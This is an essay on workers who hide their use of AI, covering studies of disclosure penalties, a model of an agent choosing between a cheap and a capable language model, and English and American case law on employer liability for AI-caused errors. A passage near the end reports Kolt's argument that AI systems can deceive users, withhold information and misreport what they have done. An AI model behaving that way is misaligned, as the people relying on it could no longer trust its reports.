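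If that is right, the penalty should vanish in a company where everybody uses AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested this at Microsoft, where 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly assigned each piece a label saying whether its author was a junior or a very senior engineer and whether the author had used AI. The AI label lowered ratings of competence by 0.07 standard deviations, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Even the largest plausible penalty was smaller than the one in the Chinese company. Reviewers did, however, give identical code lower marks for quality, readability and security when the label said a junior engineer had written it.

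One reason for caution is that four of the seven researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. More seriously, the researchers didn't check how many reviewers noticed the AI label, and a label can't bias people who overlook it. Some reviewers did notice it, but it is unclear whether most did. AI was mentioned in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on the AI-labelled code, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest.

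Even so, in the two code-review experiments and the hiring task, people who use AI didn't hold it against others. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, the penalty was smaller among people with a favourable view of technology, but it did not disappear. In the study of family doctors, the penalty was stronger among younger participants, which is evidence against the idea that it will fade with time. Familiarity may reduce the penalty most when the judge does the same job, which would reconcile these findings. An engineer who writes code with AI knows how much work is left for the author, but a patient who uses a chatbot for recipes doesn't know what a doctor does with one.

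At Microsoft, 97.8% of the engineers in the experiment had used AI to generate code. Where use is that common, workers risk least by disclosing it, but the label "used AI" also tells a reviewer almost nothing. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 50 respondents, or 5%, rejected the idea that AI use calls for special disclosure or thought the duty ran the other way, in some cases because AI had become too ordinary to mention. A larger group, 118 people, wanted colleagues to say how much AI had contributed as well as whether they had used it. One asked them to be clear about "what & how much you validated", which is more useful because a reader who knows that a memo's author has looked up every case in it can better decide how carefully to check it.

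### Confessing and being found out

Workers lose trust when they disclose that they used AI, but Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when somebody else reveals the AI use. Oliver Schilke told the University of Arizona that exposure by a third party is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". This makes sense, because a worker who is found out has both used AI and appeared to hide it.

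A worker who cares only about trust therefore has to choose between a certain, moderate loss from disclosing and a larger loss that comes only if they are found out. When no one checks, such a worker will usually keep quiet. The consulting managers suspected AI in about three quarters of all briefs but were no better than chance at telling which ones involved it, so their suspicion didn't expose the workers who had used it. Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure could make workers comply with a disclosure rule if the employer enforces it strictly, for example with detection software, but that depends on how reliable the software is and how often the employer checks.

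Workers often hide more than their use of AI. For *The Fabricated Front* (2026), workers told an AI interviewer, Claude, what they keep from managers and clients. The study argues that workplaces still treat a sent email or a closed ticket as proof of the work behind it, although with generative AI it no longer is. A worker may be happy to tell a manager "I used AI" but not want to add "and I didn't read it closely". That worker could fully comply with a rule that only requires disclosing the tool. The accounts are self-reported, and nobody observed the workers on the job, but their willingness to tell a machine what they don't tell their managers suggests that they choose whom to tell.

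### Choosing the tool in secret

Economists usually describe moral hazard as a problem of hidden effort. A worker with access to AI also makes a hidden choice of tool. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models both choices together. The agent in the model is software that picks a language model and decides how long to run it, but the logic is a useful starting point for thinking about human workers.

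The agent can use a cheap model, *L*, or a more capable and more expensive one, *H*. It also chooses *x*, the amount of text that the model generates, in *tokens* (the word fragments by which AI companies charge). The principal sees only the quality of the result. Quality rises with *x*, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a ceiling:

*q* = *M*(1 − *e*^(−*kx*))

*M* is the best the model can do and *k* is how fast it reaches that level. The contract is *linear*, meaning the agent receives a fixed share *α* of the result's value *q* and the principal keeps the rest. If each token costs *c*, the agent picks the model and the amount of text *x* that maximise *αq* − *cx*.

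For a given model, the agent goes on generating text until one more token costs as much as it earns. From this it follows that a model is not worth starting at all unless *α* exceeds *τ* = *c*/(*Mk*). Above that level, the agent's profit from the model is

*U*(*α*) = *M*[*α* − *τ* − *τ* ln(*α*/*τ*)]

Usually the cheap model has the lower *τ*, so it becomes worth using first as the agent's share of the result's value rises. The main finding is that the agent then switches at most at one share, *θ*, using the cheap model below it and the capable one above it. If the capable model is so expensive that the agent would avoid it even when keeping the entire value of the result, no contract of this kind will make the agent switch. If the capable model has the lower *τ*, the agent always uses it.

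Sreenivas and Larson fitted the model to real systems, adding the cost of the tokens a system uses before it answers. In one pairing, the agent could answer mathematics questions with a small version of Meta's Llama, which gets at most 50% right, or with a larger version that gets up to 82% right and costs four times as much per token. The switching share was 0.367. A learning program that was given the form of the profit equation, but had to learn by trial and error how good each model was, settled on 0.409.

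Under their fitted values, if the principal offers a share of 30%, the agent uses the small model and gets about 47% of the questions right, so the principal keeps 70% of 47, or about 33 points. If it offers 40%, the agent switches to the larger model and gets about 71% right, so the principal keeps 60% of 71, or about 43 points. The principal gains by paying more because the agent then uses a better model, which the principal can't observe or specify. The best offer is the smallest share that gets the agent to switch, about 37%. Adding a fixed fee doesn't affect the agent's choice, since the agent receives it whichever model it uses.

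For a human worker, the easier option might be to use a chatbot's draft unchecked, and the more laborious one to look up every source in it first. A translator on a fixed price or an employee on a salary gets no direct share of the value of good work, so the motive to check has to come from the hope of promotion or repeat business, the fear of dismissal, or pride in the job. Software has none of these motives, no rule to break and no colleagues to impress, so the model can't predict what share of the value would make a person choose to check.

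The model also leaves out the disclosure penalty. Its principal pays for quality and doesn't care which tool the agent uses, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it. Real principals do care. The consulting managers deducted hours for ChatGPT use, and Almog's evaluators deducted marks for relying on AI even when they could see the accuracy figures. These deductions give workers a reason to keep quiet. A principal who could credibly promise to judge only the result would remove that reason.

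That promise is useful only if the principal can judge the result. The basic model assumes that measuring quality is free. In an extension, the principal pays a fixed amount to check every piece of work, which leaves the best share unchanged but can make delegation not worth the money. Checking is easy for a mathematics question with a known answer or a program with a set of tests to pass, so the principal can pay for results and ignore the tool. A legal memo takes much more work to check, because somebody has to look up every case. The principal benefits most from knowing how this kind of work was done, but has to rely on a worker who may lose credit by disclosing the use of AI.

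## When an employer is liable for work its employee gave to AI

If an employee uses a chatbot without saying so and its mistake harms a customer, the employer is usually liable. It makes little difference if the employer didn't know about the chatbot, or had even banned it. English and American judges worked out most of the reasons before computers existed, in cases about carts, trucks and snow shovels where an employee had secretly let somebody else do the job.

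### What a claimant has to prove

An employer is vicariously liable only if the worker committed a wrong, the worker was an employee or something close to one, and the wrong had enough to do with the job. The wrong is usually negligence, which means the worker owed the injured person a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable loss.

An AI system cannot be negligent in law, because only a person can owe a legal duty. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues (July 2026), sets out the consequences for English law. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice that explains how existing law applies to new technology. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group the drafters consulted, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI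 system's own failures. An employer can, however, be liable if an employee "acted wrongfully while using AI", just as for any other mistake by its staff. The Taskforce's statement does not bind judges, and few such cases have reached the English courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to find it persuasive.

A claimant currently has to identify a careless human, but the law did not always require the wrongdoer to be a person. *Master's Liability for the Tort of His Servant's Assistant* (Pfeiffer, 1953) traces the employer's liability to an ancient rule that a master answered for harm done by his slaves and animals, which counted as his property. He could hand over the offender instead of paying. A legislature could similarly make employers answer for harm done by AI, or it could make AI a legal person so that vicarious liability would apply.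 The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the idea of legal personality for some AI systems in a 2025 discussion paper.

Using AI is not careless in itself. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a barrister's summary of the statement, lists ways a professional could be careless in using it, including choosing a tool without investigating it, not understanding it, and passing on its output unreviewed. A lawyer who uses AI to assess a client's chances in court without telling the client is also likely to be in breach of duty, though telling the client would not excuse a bad assessment. But a client who receives sound advice suffers no loss from not knowing that AI helped produce it. So in most claims the relevant carelessness will be the failure to check the AI's output, and the secrecy will be incidental.

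A professional can even be negligent for not using AI. The drafters give the example of a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a large volume of documents. A firm that bans AI completely therefore avoids the risks of using it but risks being negligent for not using it.

If the employee was careful, the claim fails. Suppose an analyst checks every figure against its source, but one source is a forgery that any competent analyst would have believed. The analyst has done nothing wrong, so the employer has nothing to be vicariously liable for. The customer could try to claim against the company that made the AI, but in Britain the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable without fault, generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does cover software (Vos, 2026,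 *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*), but it compensates individuals for injury and damage to property or data, not businesses for bad advice.

A purely financial loss is also harder to recover than the cost of an injury. English courts generally allow a negligence claim over bad information only if the adviser took on responsibility towards the person who relied on it. That responsibility usually extends to a customer who paid for a report but not to a stranger who found it online.

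An employee's secret use of AI can make a claim against the employer easier to prove. Mandagere explains that when a defendant's breach of duty has left a gap in the evidence, courts may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The drafters suggest that this could apply when a professional should have recorded a decision about whether an AI output was reliable but did not. An employee who hides the use of a chatbot is unlikely to have kept a record of checking it, so a court may be more critical of the employer's evidence.

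The claimant must also show that the worker's relationship with the employer is of a kind that can make the employer liable. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank was not vicariously liable for a doctor who examined its job applicants, because he was in business on his own account and the bank was one of his clients. American courts mainly consider whether the employer had the right to control how the worker did the job, and an analyst on the payroll meets both this test and the UK one.

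An employer is more likely to dispute that the wrong was connected to the worker's job. English courts ask whether it was so closely connected with what the worker was authorised to do that they can fairly treat it as done in the course of employment. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. Under it, workers act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control, but not when they follow an independent course of conduct that they don't intend to serve the employer at all. An analyst who uses a chatbot to finish a report is doing assigned work, even if the analyst's reason is to leave early.

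### The employee's secret helper

In *Booth v Mister* (1835), an English servant named Usher was in charge of his master's cart but had given the reins to a man who did not work for the master. The cart hit the plaintiff's carriage, and Lord Abinger held the master liable because it was "the same as if the servant had held them himself". Pfeiffer, then a law student in Denver, found that over the next century courts explained this kind of liability in three ways. Some held that the employee was negligent in handing over the work or failing to control the helper. Others treated the helper as the employee's *alter ego*, and still others as an instrument in the employee's hands.

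The simplest ground for holding an employer liable is the employee's own negligence. Pfeiffer cites *Engelhart v Farrant* (1897), in which an English employer sent out two servants with a cart and told the driver never to leave it unattended. The driver went to get oil for his lamp, and the other servant, a boy of 17, drove the cart and injured the plaintiff. The employer was liable because the driver should have foreseen this. In a Californian case from 1877 that is closer to office work, a Western Union telegraph clerk often let a helper, whom the company had never employed, send and receive messages. While the clerk was out, the helper wired a bank to send money and ran off with the money. The court held Western Union liable because the clerk's job included keeping unauthorised people off the wires.

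This ground fails if handing over the work was reasonable. A truck driver in Maine let a friend drive, and the friend injured someone. The court found no negligence in letting the friend drive because he was a competent driver, so the employer did not have to pay. The highest court of New Mexico used similar reasoning to reverse an $18,000 verdict against a car dealer. The dealer's sales manager had asked an acquaintance to show a pickup truck to a possible buyer, whose wife drove it away and killed a child. Section 241 of the first *Restatement of Agency* makes an employer liable if the employee should have realised that the person taking over posed an undue risk, and the manager had no reason to suspect such a risk.

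An employee who reasonably hands work to someone else may still be negligent afterward. The Supreme Court of Canada held an employer liable after its employee Colby let a man named Wilkie drive the truck and sat beside him. Colby still had a duty to keep a lookout and prevent Wilkie's mistakes, and he did neither.

An employee's own care matters less when a court treats the helper's negligence as the employee's. A Californian driver who grew tired on a long trip let his wife drive. He had no authority to let her, but the court treated her negligence as his, and therefore as his employer's. Courts that reason this way have usually required the employee to be present.

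The instrument theory comes from Wright (1860), in *Althorf v. Wolfe*. A New York homeowner told his servant Fagan to clear the snow off the roof, and Fagan brought in a man named Cashan to help. Ice from one of their shovels killed a passer-by. It was uncertain whose shovel it was, but the court held that this made no difference. Wright reasoned that Fagan was directing Cashan "as much as he directed and controlled the shovel in his own hands". Gaynor (1909), in *Ellefson v. Singer*, relied on the case to hold that a landlord would be liable for a woman the janitor had employed to do his work, even if the landlord had not known or consented.

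The Supreme Court of Alabama took the idea further in *Emison v. Wylam Ice Cream Co.*, where an employee told a boy to drive the employer's truck to a certain place and went elsewhere himself. The court treated an absent employee the same as one who stands beside the helper, provided the helper is carrying out the employee's task at the employee's direction. It didn't matter that both the employee and the boy knew they were disobeying orders. But the court would not have held the employer liable for a substitute if the employee had abandoned the job altogether.

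Holland (1951), in *Whiteside v. Harvey*, used all three grounds in one opinion for the Supreme Court of Colorado. A truck driver asked his father to take over and then fell asleep. The father apparently pressed the accelerator instead of the brake and drove into a building. Holland called the father an instrumentality in his son's hands and his son's alter ego, and added that it was negligent to give the truck to someone unfamiliar with it and go to sleep. The employer was liable even though it said it had expressly forbidden the driver to hand over the truck.

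### Courts that refused

Other courts protected the employer's right to choose who works for it. In *Butler v. Mechanics Iron Foundry Co* (Carroll, 1927), the foundry's driver, Welch, had orders to carry no passengers but let Doyle, a licensed chauffeur, ride with him and then drive. Doyle panicked when he saw a car coming, opened the throttle instead of closing it, and hit the car. Carroll held for the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts that the foundry was "free to select his own servants" and was not liable for the acts of an intruder. Welch's presence in the truck did not change the result, because he had no authority to let Doyle drive and there was no evidence that he could have prevented the crash at the last moment.

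Mitchell gave the best-known statement of this reasoning in *Haluptzok v. Great Northern Railway Co* (1893), writing that a man who must answer for his servants should have "the exclusive right to determine who they shall be". Pfeiffer lists the case among the refusals, but the railway lost. Its station agent in a Minnesota village had let a young man practise telegraphy in the office in return for help with tickets and freight, and for more than a year nobody at the railway objected. When a newer helper on similar terms ran a hand truck into a child, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a jury could infer the railway's consent because it had tolerated the arrangement for so long. Both helpers still worked there at the time of the trial, which also counted against the railway.

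Mitchell also called *Althorf* "very unsatisfactory", because the judges gave so many reasons that it was hard to tell which had decided the case. Within a year of *Whiteside*, the Colorado court refused to hold an employer liable when an employee asked another man to drive a tractor up a hill and the tractor rolled back down. Justice Alter, who had concurred in *Whiteside*, wrote for the court that the employee had no authority to engage the helper, and that taking the tractor was in any case a trespass. Pfeiffer thought the two decisions inconsistent, and they do seem to be.

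The courts agreed that an employee without authority to hire cannot make a stranger the employer's servant. Under section 81 of the *Restatement of Agency*, a servant also normally has no authority to let someone else do the work. The courts disagreed, however, about whether the employer was still liable for the employee who brought the stranger in.

### Is a chatbot a helper or a tool?

A court can apply the first ground, the employee's negligence, to AI with almost no change. An analyst who sends a customer a chatbot's figures without reading them has personally been careless, and the customer does not need to prove anything about the chatbot's state of mind. The Maine case complicates this, because a very accurate AI system might be treated like a competent driver. If so, the analyst was entitled to let it write the report, and the customer's claim has to rest on the analyst's failure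 to check the report.

That claim is stronger against an analyst than against a passenger in a truck, because Welch had only a moment to stop Doyle, while an analyst can read a report for as long as necessary before sending it. An employer that relied on *Butler* would have to explain why its analyst could do nothing about an error that had been in the draft for hours.

The idea of the helper as the employee's other self fits software poorly, because it makes the employer liable for the helper's negligence and a chatbot cannot be negligent. Treating the chatbot as an instrument seems more natural, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* already classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. But Cashan was an instrument only by analogy. He was a person who could be careless, and the court attributed his carelessness to Fagan and then to the homeowner. A program cannot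 be careless, so the claimant still has to show that the person using it was, which is the first ground again.

These cases therefore help outsiders less than they first seem to. Even if the tired Californian driver had acted reasonably in letting his wife take over, his employer would still have been liable, because his wife's negligent driving counted as his. But if a careful analyst relies on an AI system that fails in a way no reasonable person would have caught, there is no second human whose negligence a court can attribute to the analyst.

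An employer might answer that *Butler* should protect it, because it has as much reason to choose its AI systems as to choose its staff. This argument has some force, since models differ greatly in how often they invent answers, and a firm that tested and paid for one system did not choose the free one on an analyst's phone. But Mitchell and Carroll were worried that an employee could create a new servant for whose negligence the employer would have to pay, and software cannot become anyone's servant. A customer who sues over an AI error wants to hold the employer responsible for the analyst, whom the employer did choose.

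An employer could draw an argument from Carroll's opinion, which treated Welch's decision to let Doyle drive as outside his job. But Doyle took over the work the foundry paid Welch to do, whereas an analyst who uses a chatbot normally still decides what to ask, puts the answer into the report and sends it. The analyst resembles Welch only if the AI system does the whole job and the analyst does not even look at the result. Even then, the less attention the analyst gives the work, the stronger the evidence of the analyst's own negligence.

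### Whether a ban takes AI use outside the job

So it is more natural to treat a chatbot as a forbidden tool than as an unauthorised helper. American courts have a rule for such tools, though they disagree about how strict it is. Section 239 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) protects an employer when an employee negligently uses something substantially different in kind from what the employer authorised, or something that both understand the employer has no right to control.

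In *Wright v. Globe Porcelain Co* (Kilkenny, 1962), a New Jersey appeals court considered this rule. Gibson, a labourer without a driving licence, had the job of loading a company truck. After he scraped the paint off a truck a few weeks earlier, his supervisor had ordered him never to drive one again. When he had filled one side and the driver was at lunch, he backed the truck into the street to turn it around and hit a passing car, causing $710 of damage. The trial court dismissed the claim against the company because of the ban.

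Kilkenny thought that the rule on forbidden tools, taken literally, would be "artificial and mischievous". A ban is evidence of what the job includes, but a court must also consider everything else. He sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Gibson had implied authority to turn the truck, given that this was the normal way to load the other side and Gibson would otherwise have had to stand idle.

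In one case Kilkenny discussed, a supermarket company had warned a meat manager not to use his own car for business, then ordered him to deliver some meat a mile away without providing a way to do it. He told a clerk to take the car, and the clerk drove negligently. The company was liable, partly because it knew the manager had used the car for business before and had not done enough to stop him. An employer that bans chatbots and then sets deadlines nobody can meet without one is in a similar position.

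Under section 239, much would depend on which AI tools the employer allows. If a firm gives its staff one chatbot and an analyst uses another, the two are hardly different in kind. A firm that permits no generative AI has a better argument against liability. It could also cite the section's wording on control, since it doesn't control a personal account on a personal phone. That is probably an American employer's strongest argument, although the firm still decides whether the analyst's report goes out and could have someone check it first.

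English law is less favourable to employers. In *Ilkiw v Samuels* (1963), a lorry driver had strict orders to let nobody else drive. While collecting a load, he let another man move the lorry without asking whether he could drive. The other man could not drive, and he injured the claimant. The Court of Appeal held the employer liable for the driver's own negligence in handing over the lorry. Lord Justice Diplock reasoned that courts should look at the job broadly and not divide it into activities, each with its own rules. The driver's job was to collect the load, and he was still doing it when he let the other man move the lorry.

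The same court went further in *Rose v Plenty* (1976). A dairy had forbidden its milkmen to use children as helpers. One milkman used a boy anyway and injured him by driving carelessly. A majority held the dairy liable because the milkman was still delivering its milk. English courts distinguish between an order about how to do the job, which rarely protects the employer, and a limit on what the job is, which may. A rule against using ChatGPT for client reports is an order about how to do the job, since an analyst who breaks it is still writing reports for the firm.

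The limits of a worker's job could matter when AI lets workers do things they are not qualified for. Before chatbots, a receptionist at a property firm would probably have had to refuse to draft a lease for a tenant. Now the receptionist might use a chatbot to draft one and hand it over as the firm's work. The firm could argue that it did not employ the receptionist to draft leases, much as Globe Porcelain could argue that it had hired Gibson to load trucks and not to drive them.

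An employee who acts for purely personal reasons can also be acting outside the scope of the job. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor leaked his colleagues' payroll details, and the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. Using the office chatbot to write reports for a private sideline would be another example. Using AI to save time on the employer's own work is different because the employer still gets the work.

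A ban that nobody enforces protects an employer even less. In *French v. Manning*, an employee drove a car despite a general order from one of the employers, and the court held that a jury could find the order had become "a dead letter". PagerDuty's survey suggests that this may be happening to some AI bans, since about half of the workers who had used a forbidden tool had received informal feedback on it. If a manager only tells an employee to be more careful with ChatGPT next time, a later court may reasonably ask whether the ban still existed. Similarly, in *Haluptzok*, the railway's failure to object helped to establish its consent.

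### One wrong figure

Suppose a consulting firm advises a bakery chain on where to open a shop. The firm's analyst asks a chatbot how many people pass each site, receives an invented figure for one site, and puts it in the report without checking it or mentioning the chatbot. The bakery chain leases that site and loses £80,000.

If the analyst is an employee, the firm will almost certainly have to pay. The bakery may not need to rely on vicarious liability, because it has a contract with the firm, and English law reads into such a contract a promise to do the work with reasonable care and skill. Including an invented figure without checking it breaks that promise. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce's drafters expect contract to be the main way of allocating losses from AI, so any clause limiting the firm's liability will matter more than the case law. If the bakery sues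 in negligence, it can argue that the analyst failed to check the figure, worked for the firm, and was writing the firm's report at the time. It is no defence that the firm didn't know about the chatbot or, in England, that it had banned using one.

If the analyst is a freelancer with several other clients, the firm is not vicariously liable, provided the analyst really is an independent contractor. Courts look at how the two actually work together, so calling the analyst a freelancer is not enough. The bakery is barely affected, because the firm promised it a careful report and is still bound by that promise if it pays someone else to write it. The change matters more to a third party, such as a bank that lent money in reliance on the report, because it can no longer rely on the firm's vicarious liability. The bank would have to show that the freelancer owed it a duty, or that the firm was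 itself at fault, perhaps for choosing the freelancer badly or for putting its name to a report that nobody had checked.

A third party may also be able to rely on apparent authority. What someone says on a principal's behalf can bind the principal if the principal's own conduct has led outsiders to reasonably believe that the person speaks for it. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, this can make a principal liable for an agent's negligent statements even if the agent is not an employee. If the firm gave the freelancer a company email address and introduced the freelancer to the bank as "our analyst", the bank has a reasonable argument. The freelancer's own claim to speak for the firm would not be enough.

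Some duties, which lawyers call *non-delegable*, remain with the principal however carefully it chooses a contractor. Hospitals owe such a duty to their patients, and employers owe their staff a safe system of work. The Taskforce added non-delegable duties to the final version of its statement, giving the example of an NHS trust that uses a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, even if, as A&O Shearman puts it, the trust took "all reasonable steps". The trust can then claim a contribution from the developer. The duty therefore gives some patients a claim they would otherwise lack when nobody at the hospital was careless.

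A non-delegable duty may not fill the whole gap. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, point out that these duties are rare and trace their modern definition to *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a UK Supreme Court decision about a school pupil's swimming lesson. By their summary, the principal is liable for a contractor's negligence in performing the function the contractor took over. A diagnostic tool cannot be negligent, so a patient might still have to show that the developer was. The summaries of the Taskforce's statement describe the trust's liability more broadly, and a court will eventually have to decide which account is right. These duties don't help the bakery, because advice about shop locations is an ordinary commercial service and the firm's duties are those in its contract.

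In a third version, the analyst is an employee again and has connected a personal AI agent to the work mailbox. The bakery emails to ask how busy the site is, and the agent invents a figure and replies under the analyst's name while the analyst is asleep. The analyst was careless in connecting the agent and leaving it to answer customers unsupervised, not in failing to check a message the analyst never saw.

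This is close to *Engelhart v Farrant*, where the cart corresponds to the mailbox and the boy to the agent. The analyst cannot easily argue that the agent's own decision was the real cause of the loss. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce's drafters compare an autonomous AI system to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. The telegraph case may be even closer. Western Union was liable because its clerk had a duty to keep other people off the wires, and an employee with a work mailbox probably has a similar duty. If so, a policy against connecting outside software to company email would help the bakery show that guarding the mailbox was part of the analyst's job.

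The bakery can also argue that the email was the firm's own statement. A&O Shearman reports that an English court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as those of a business when the chatbot appears to communicate with the business's authority. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* describes a case in which a court attributed a chatbot's answers to the company rather than to an independent third party. Those businesses had chosen to use their chatbots, whereas the consulting firm never put the agent forward to represent it and may not have known the agent existed. But the firm did put the analyst forward, and the bakery received what looked like an ordinary email from the analyst, with no label or disclaimer to make it suspect otherwise.

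A claim for fraud would be much harder, because deceit requires a human being who knew that the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and who meant someone to act on it. An analyst who simply trusted the agent too much was negligent at most. If the agent had promised a discount instead of inventing a figure, contract law and apparent authority would determine whether the firm had to honour it. A customer who had always agreed prices with that analyst by email would have a good case.

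The firm may then want the agent's developer to share the cost, but lawyers read the Taskforce's statement differently on this point. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for its autonomous actions. A&O Shearman stresses that courts may find it difficult to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable unless they develop the existing law. Both can be right, because a developer is responsible for more when its product acts alone, but the product's behaviour is also harder to foresee. Until a court decides the point, a firm whose employee connected the agent without permission should expect to compensate the bakery before trying to recover any of the cost from the developer.

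## What the worker owes the principal, and what the principal is taken to know

Once the consulting firm has compensated the bakery for the invented figure, it may ask whether its analyst also wronged the firm. In American law, that depends mainly on the duties agents owe their principals. Employees are agents, and so are contractors who act on a client's behalf and under its control. A freelancer who only sells a finished report may not be an agent, in which case the client has to rely on the contract.

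### Instructions, care and candour

Section 8.09 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to stay within the authority the principal has given and to follow lawful instructions. Agents have authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, so a worker told only to write a report by Friday has to work out whether using a chatbot is acceptable. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that agents must interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes have to ask. An analyst whose colleagues openly use the firm's chatbot can probably assume that the firm allows it, but if a manager asks for "your own view", the analyst can't reasonably get that view from a chatbot.

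A worker has no room to interpret a clear ban. DeMott (2017), who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Corporate Officers as Agents* that an agent who disregards an instruction must compensate the principal for any resulting loss, even if the agent believed they knew better.

Agents must also work with care, competence and diligence. Ordinary negligence is enough to make them liable, and the standard reflects the skills they have or claim to have. A specialist in retail property who passes on an absurd visitor count is therefore more clearly at fault than a trainee who does the same.

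A careful worker can still be liable for disobeying an instruction. Suppose the firm had guaranteed its figures to the bakery, and the analyst had checked the chatbot's work as well as any competent analyst would but still missed an error. The firm would have to pay the bakery under its guarantee and could not claim against the analyst for carelessness. If it had banned chatbots, it could claim against the analyst for disobedience, though the ban would give it little protection against the bakery.

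The duty in section 8.11 bears most directly on secrecy. As Kolt quotes it, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the principal would wish to have or that are material to the agent's duties. Agents must also disclose their own breaches, so a worker who has broken a ban on AI must tell the principal.

### When AI use is a fact the principal would want

A principal who learned that a worker had run a spelling check would normally do nothing differently, so the worker has no reason to report it unless the document is confidential. *Hasta la vista, confidentiality* (Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2026), which discusses Australian law, contrasts using ChatGPT to improve the grammar of a document that contains nothing confidential with uploading an entire investigation report. Even a small correction can require the worker to send the whole text to an outside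 company. The Restatement's rule on confidential information may not cover this, because it forbids use for the agent's purposes or a third party's, and the worker is doing the principal's work. An employer would do better to rely on a confidentiality clause.

Whether a worker should report an AI-written first draft depends largely on how carefully the worker then checked it. If the analyst has compared every figure with its source, the firm has less need to know that AI wrote the draft, although it may still want to know if it bills by the hour or has promised a client not to use AI. If nobody has checked the draft, almost any principal would want to know so that they could have someone check it.

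The duty to disclose is strongest when AI has supplied a professional judgement. A client who hires a valuer pays for that valuer's opinion of what a building is worth. If the valuer adopts a chatbot's figure, the client does not get what it paid for, even if the figure is reasonable. A valuer who reaches a figure alone and then asks a chatbot for objections has much less to disclose.

These are judgements about what a particular principal would want, and a principal can settle them by telling the worker. If the worker reasonably understands that the principal doesn't want to hear about AI use, keeping quiet may not breach the duty.

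Most principals are firms rather than individuals, as Donald Langevoort explained in *Agency Law Inside the Corporation: Problems of Candor and Knowledge* (2003), which Kolt cites. The two problems are linked because a firm learns what its staff know only if they pass it on. The law therefore needs a duty of candour and a rule for what the firm is taken to know when staff breach that duty.

The duty applies even to the most senior staff. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016), which DeMott discusses, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that corporate officers must give the board the information it needs. Yahoo's chief executive had allegedly withheld a job candidate's name from a board committee while asking it to approve the candidate's large pay package, and had later given it inaccurate terms. Yahoo dismissed the candidate fourteen months after the hiring and owed about $60 million in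 severance. The court let a shareholder inspect the company's records but did not decide whether the chief executive had breached any duty.

DeMott values the case because it separates candour from loyalty. An officer can breach the duty to inform without seeking personal gain, and the same should be true of an analyst who hides a chatbot's role to spare a busy manager worry. But O'Hare (2019) argues that the decision made an already murky area of law "even murkier", and examines a company bylaw that would spell out the duty to inform. An employer can similarly specify in its contracts which uses of AI staff must report.

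### Why a chatbot is not a subagent

An agent who passes on part of a job may be appointing a *subagent*, which Section 3.15 defines as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. According to Kolt, an agent has this authority when the principal's words or conduct give the agent reason to believe that the principal consents, or when an emergency requires action and the agent can't reach the principal.

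A chatbot can't be a subagent, because a subagent must be a person, and the Restatement counts as persons only individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can have rights and obligations. The worker is therefore as responsible for the chatbot's output as for their own work. An analyst who tells the firm that ChatGPT made a mistake is still responsible for it.

This does not make the worker liable for every mistake the AI makes. If the analyst appoints a human assistant, the analyst answers for the assistant's careless mistakes, even after choosing and supervising the assistant well. A chatbot can't be careless, so when it makes a mistake the analyst answers only for their own carelessness, disobedience or silence. A worker may take on less legal risk by using a chatbot than a reliable colleague. Courts could reduce the difference by expecting more checking from people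 who use a tool known to invent facts.

Kolt wants to apply ideas from agency law to the AI systems themselves. An AI agent may know things its user doesn't, have to interpret vague instructions, act against the user's interests, or start other AI agents to do part of the work. Kolt asks whether those agents should report only to the system that created them or also to the human at the top.

Several legal scholars have rejected the comparison between software and human agents. DeMott likened software agents in 2006 to "a typewriter, a calculator, or a fax machine", and Margaret Radin observed in 2000 that computers do not embezzle. Kolt replies that AI systems can now deceive their users and withhold information from them. But Kolt concedes that it is hard to establish what an AI system "knows", and that pay and penalties, the usual ways of keeping agents loyal, may not work on something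 that doesn't care about money. The philosopher Matthew Oliver adds that programming an AI system to care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

Kolt is right that the comparison with a calculator no longer fits well. But this evidence doesn't make an AI system a subagent, because a system can mislead its user without owing the user a legal duty. The evidence does affect how much care a worker should take, because someone who knows that an AI agent may misreport what it has done has less excuse for passing on its report unchecked.

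### The partner's honest answer

Suppose the bakery asks the partner in charge whether the firm used AI for its report. The partner sincerely says no, but the analyst, who isn't in the room, drafted half of it with a chatbot.

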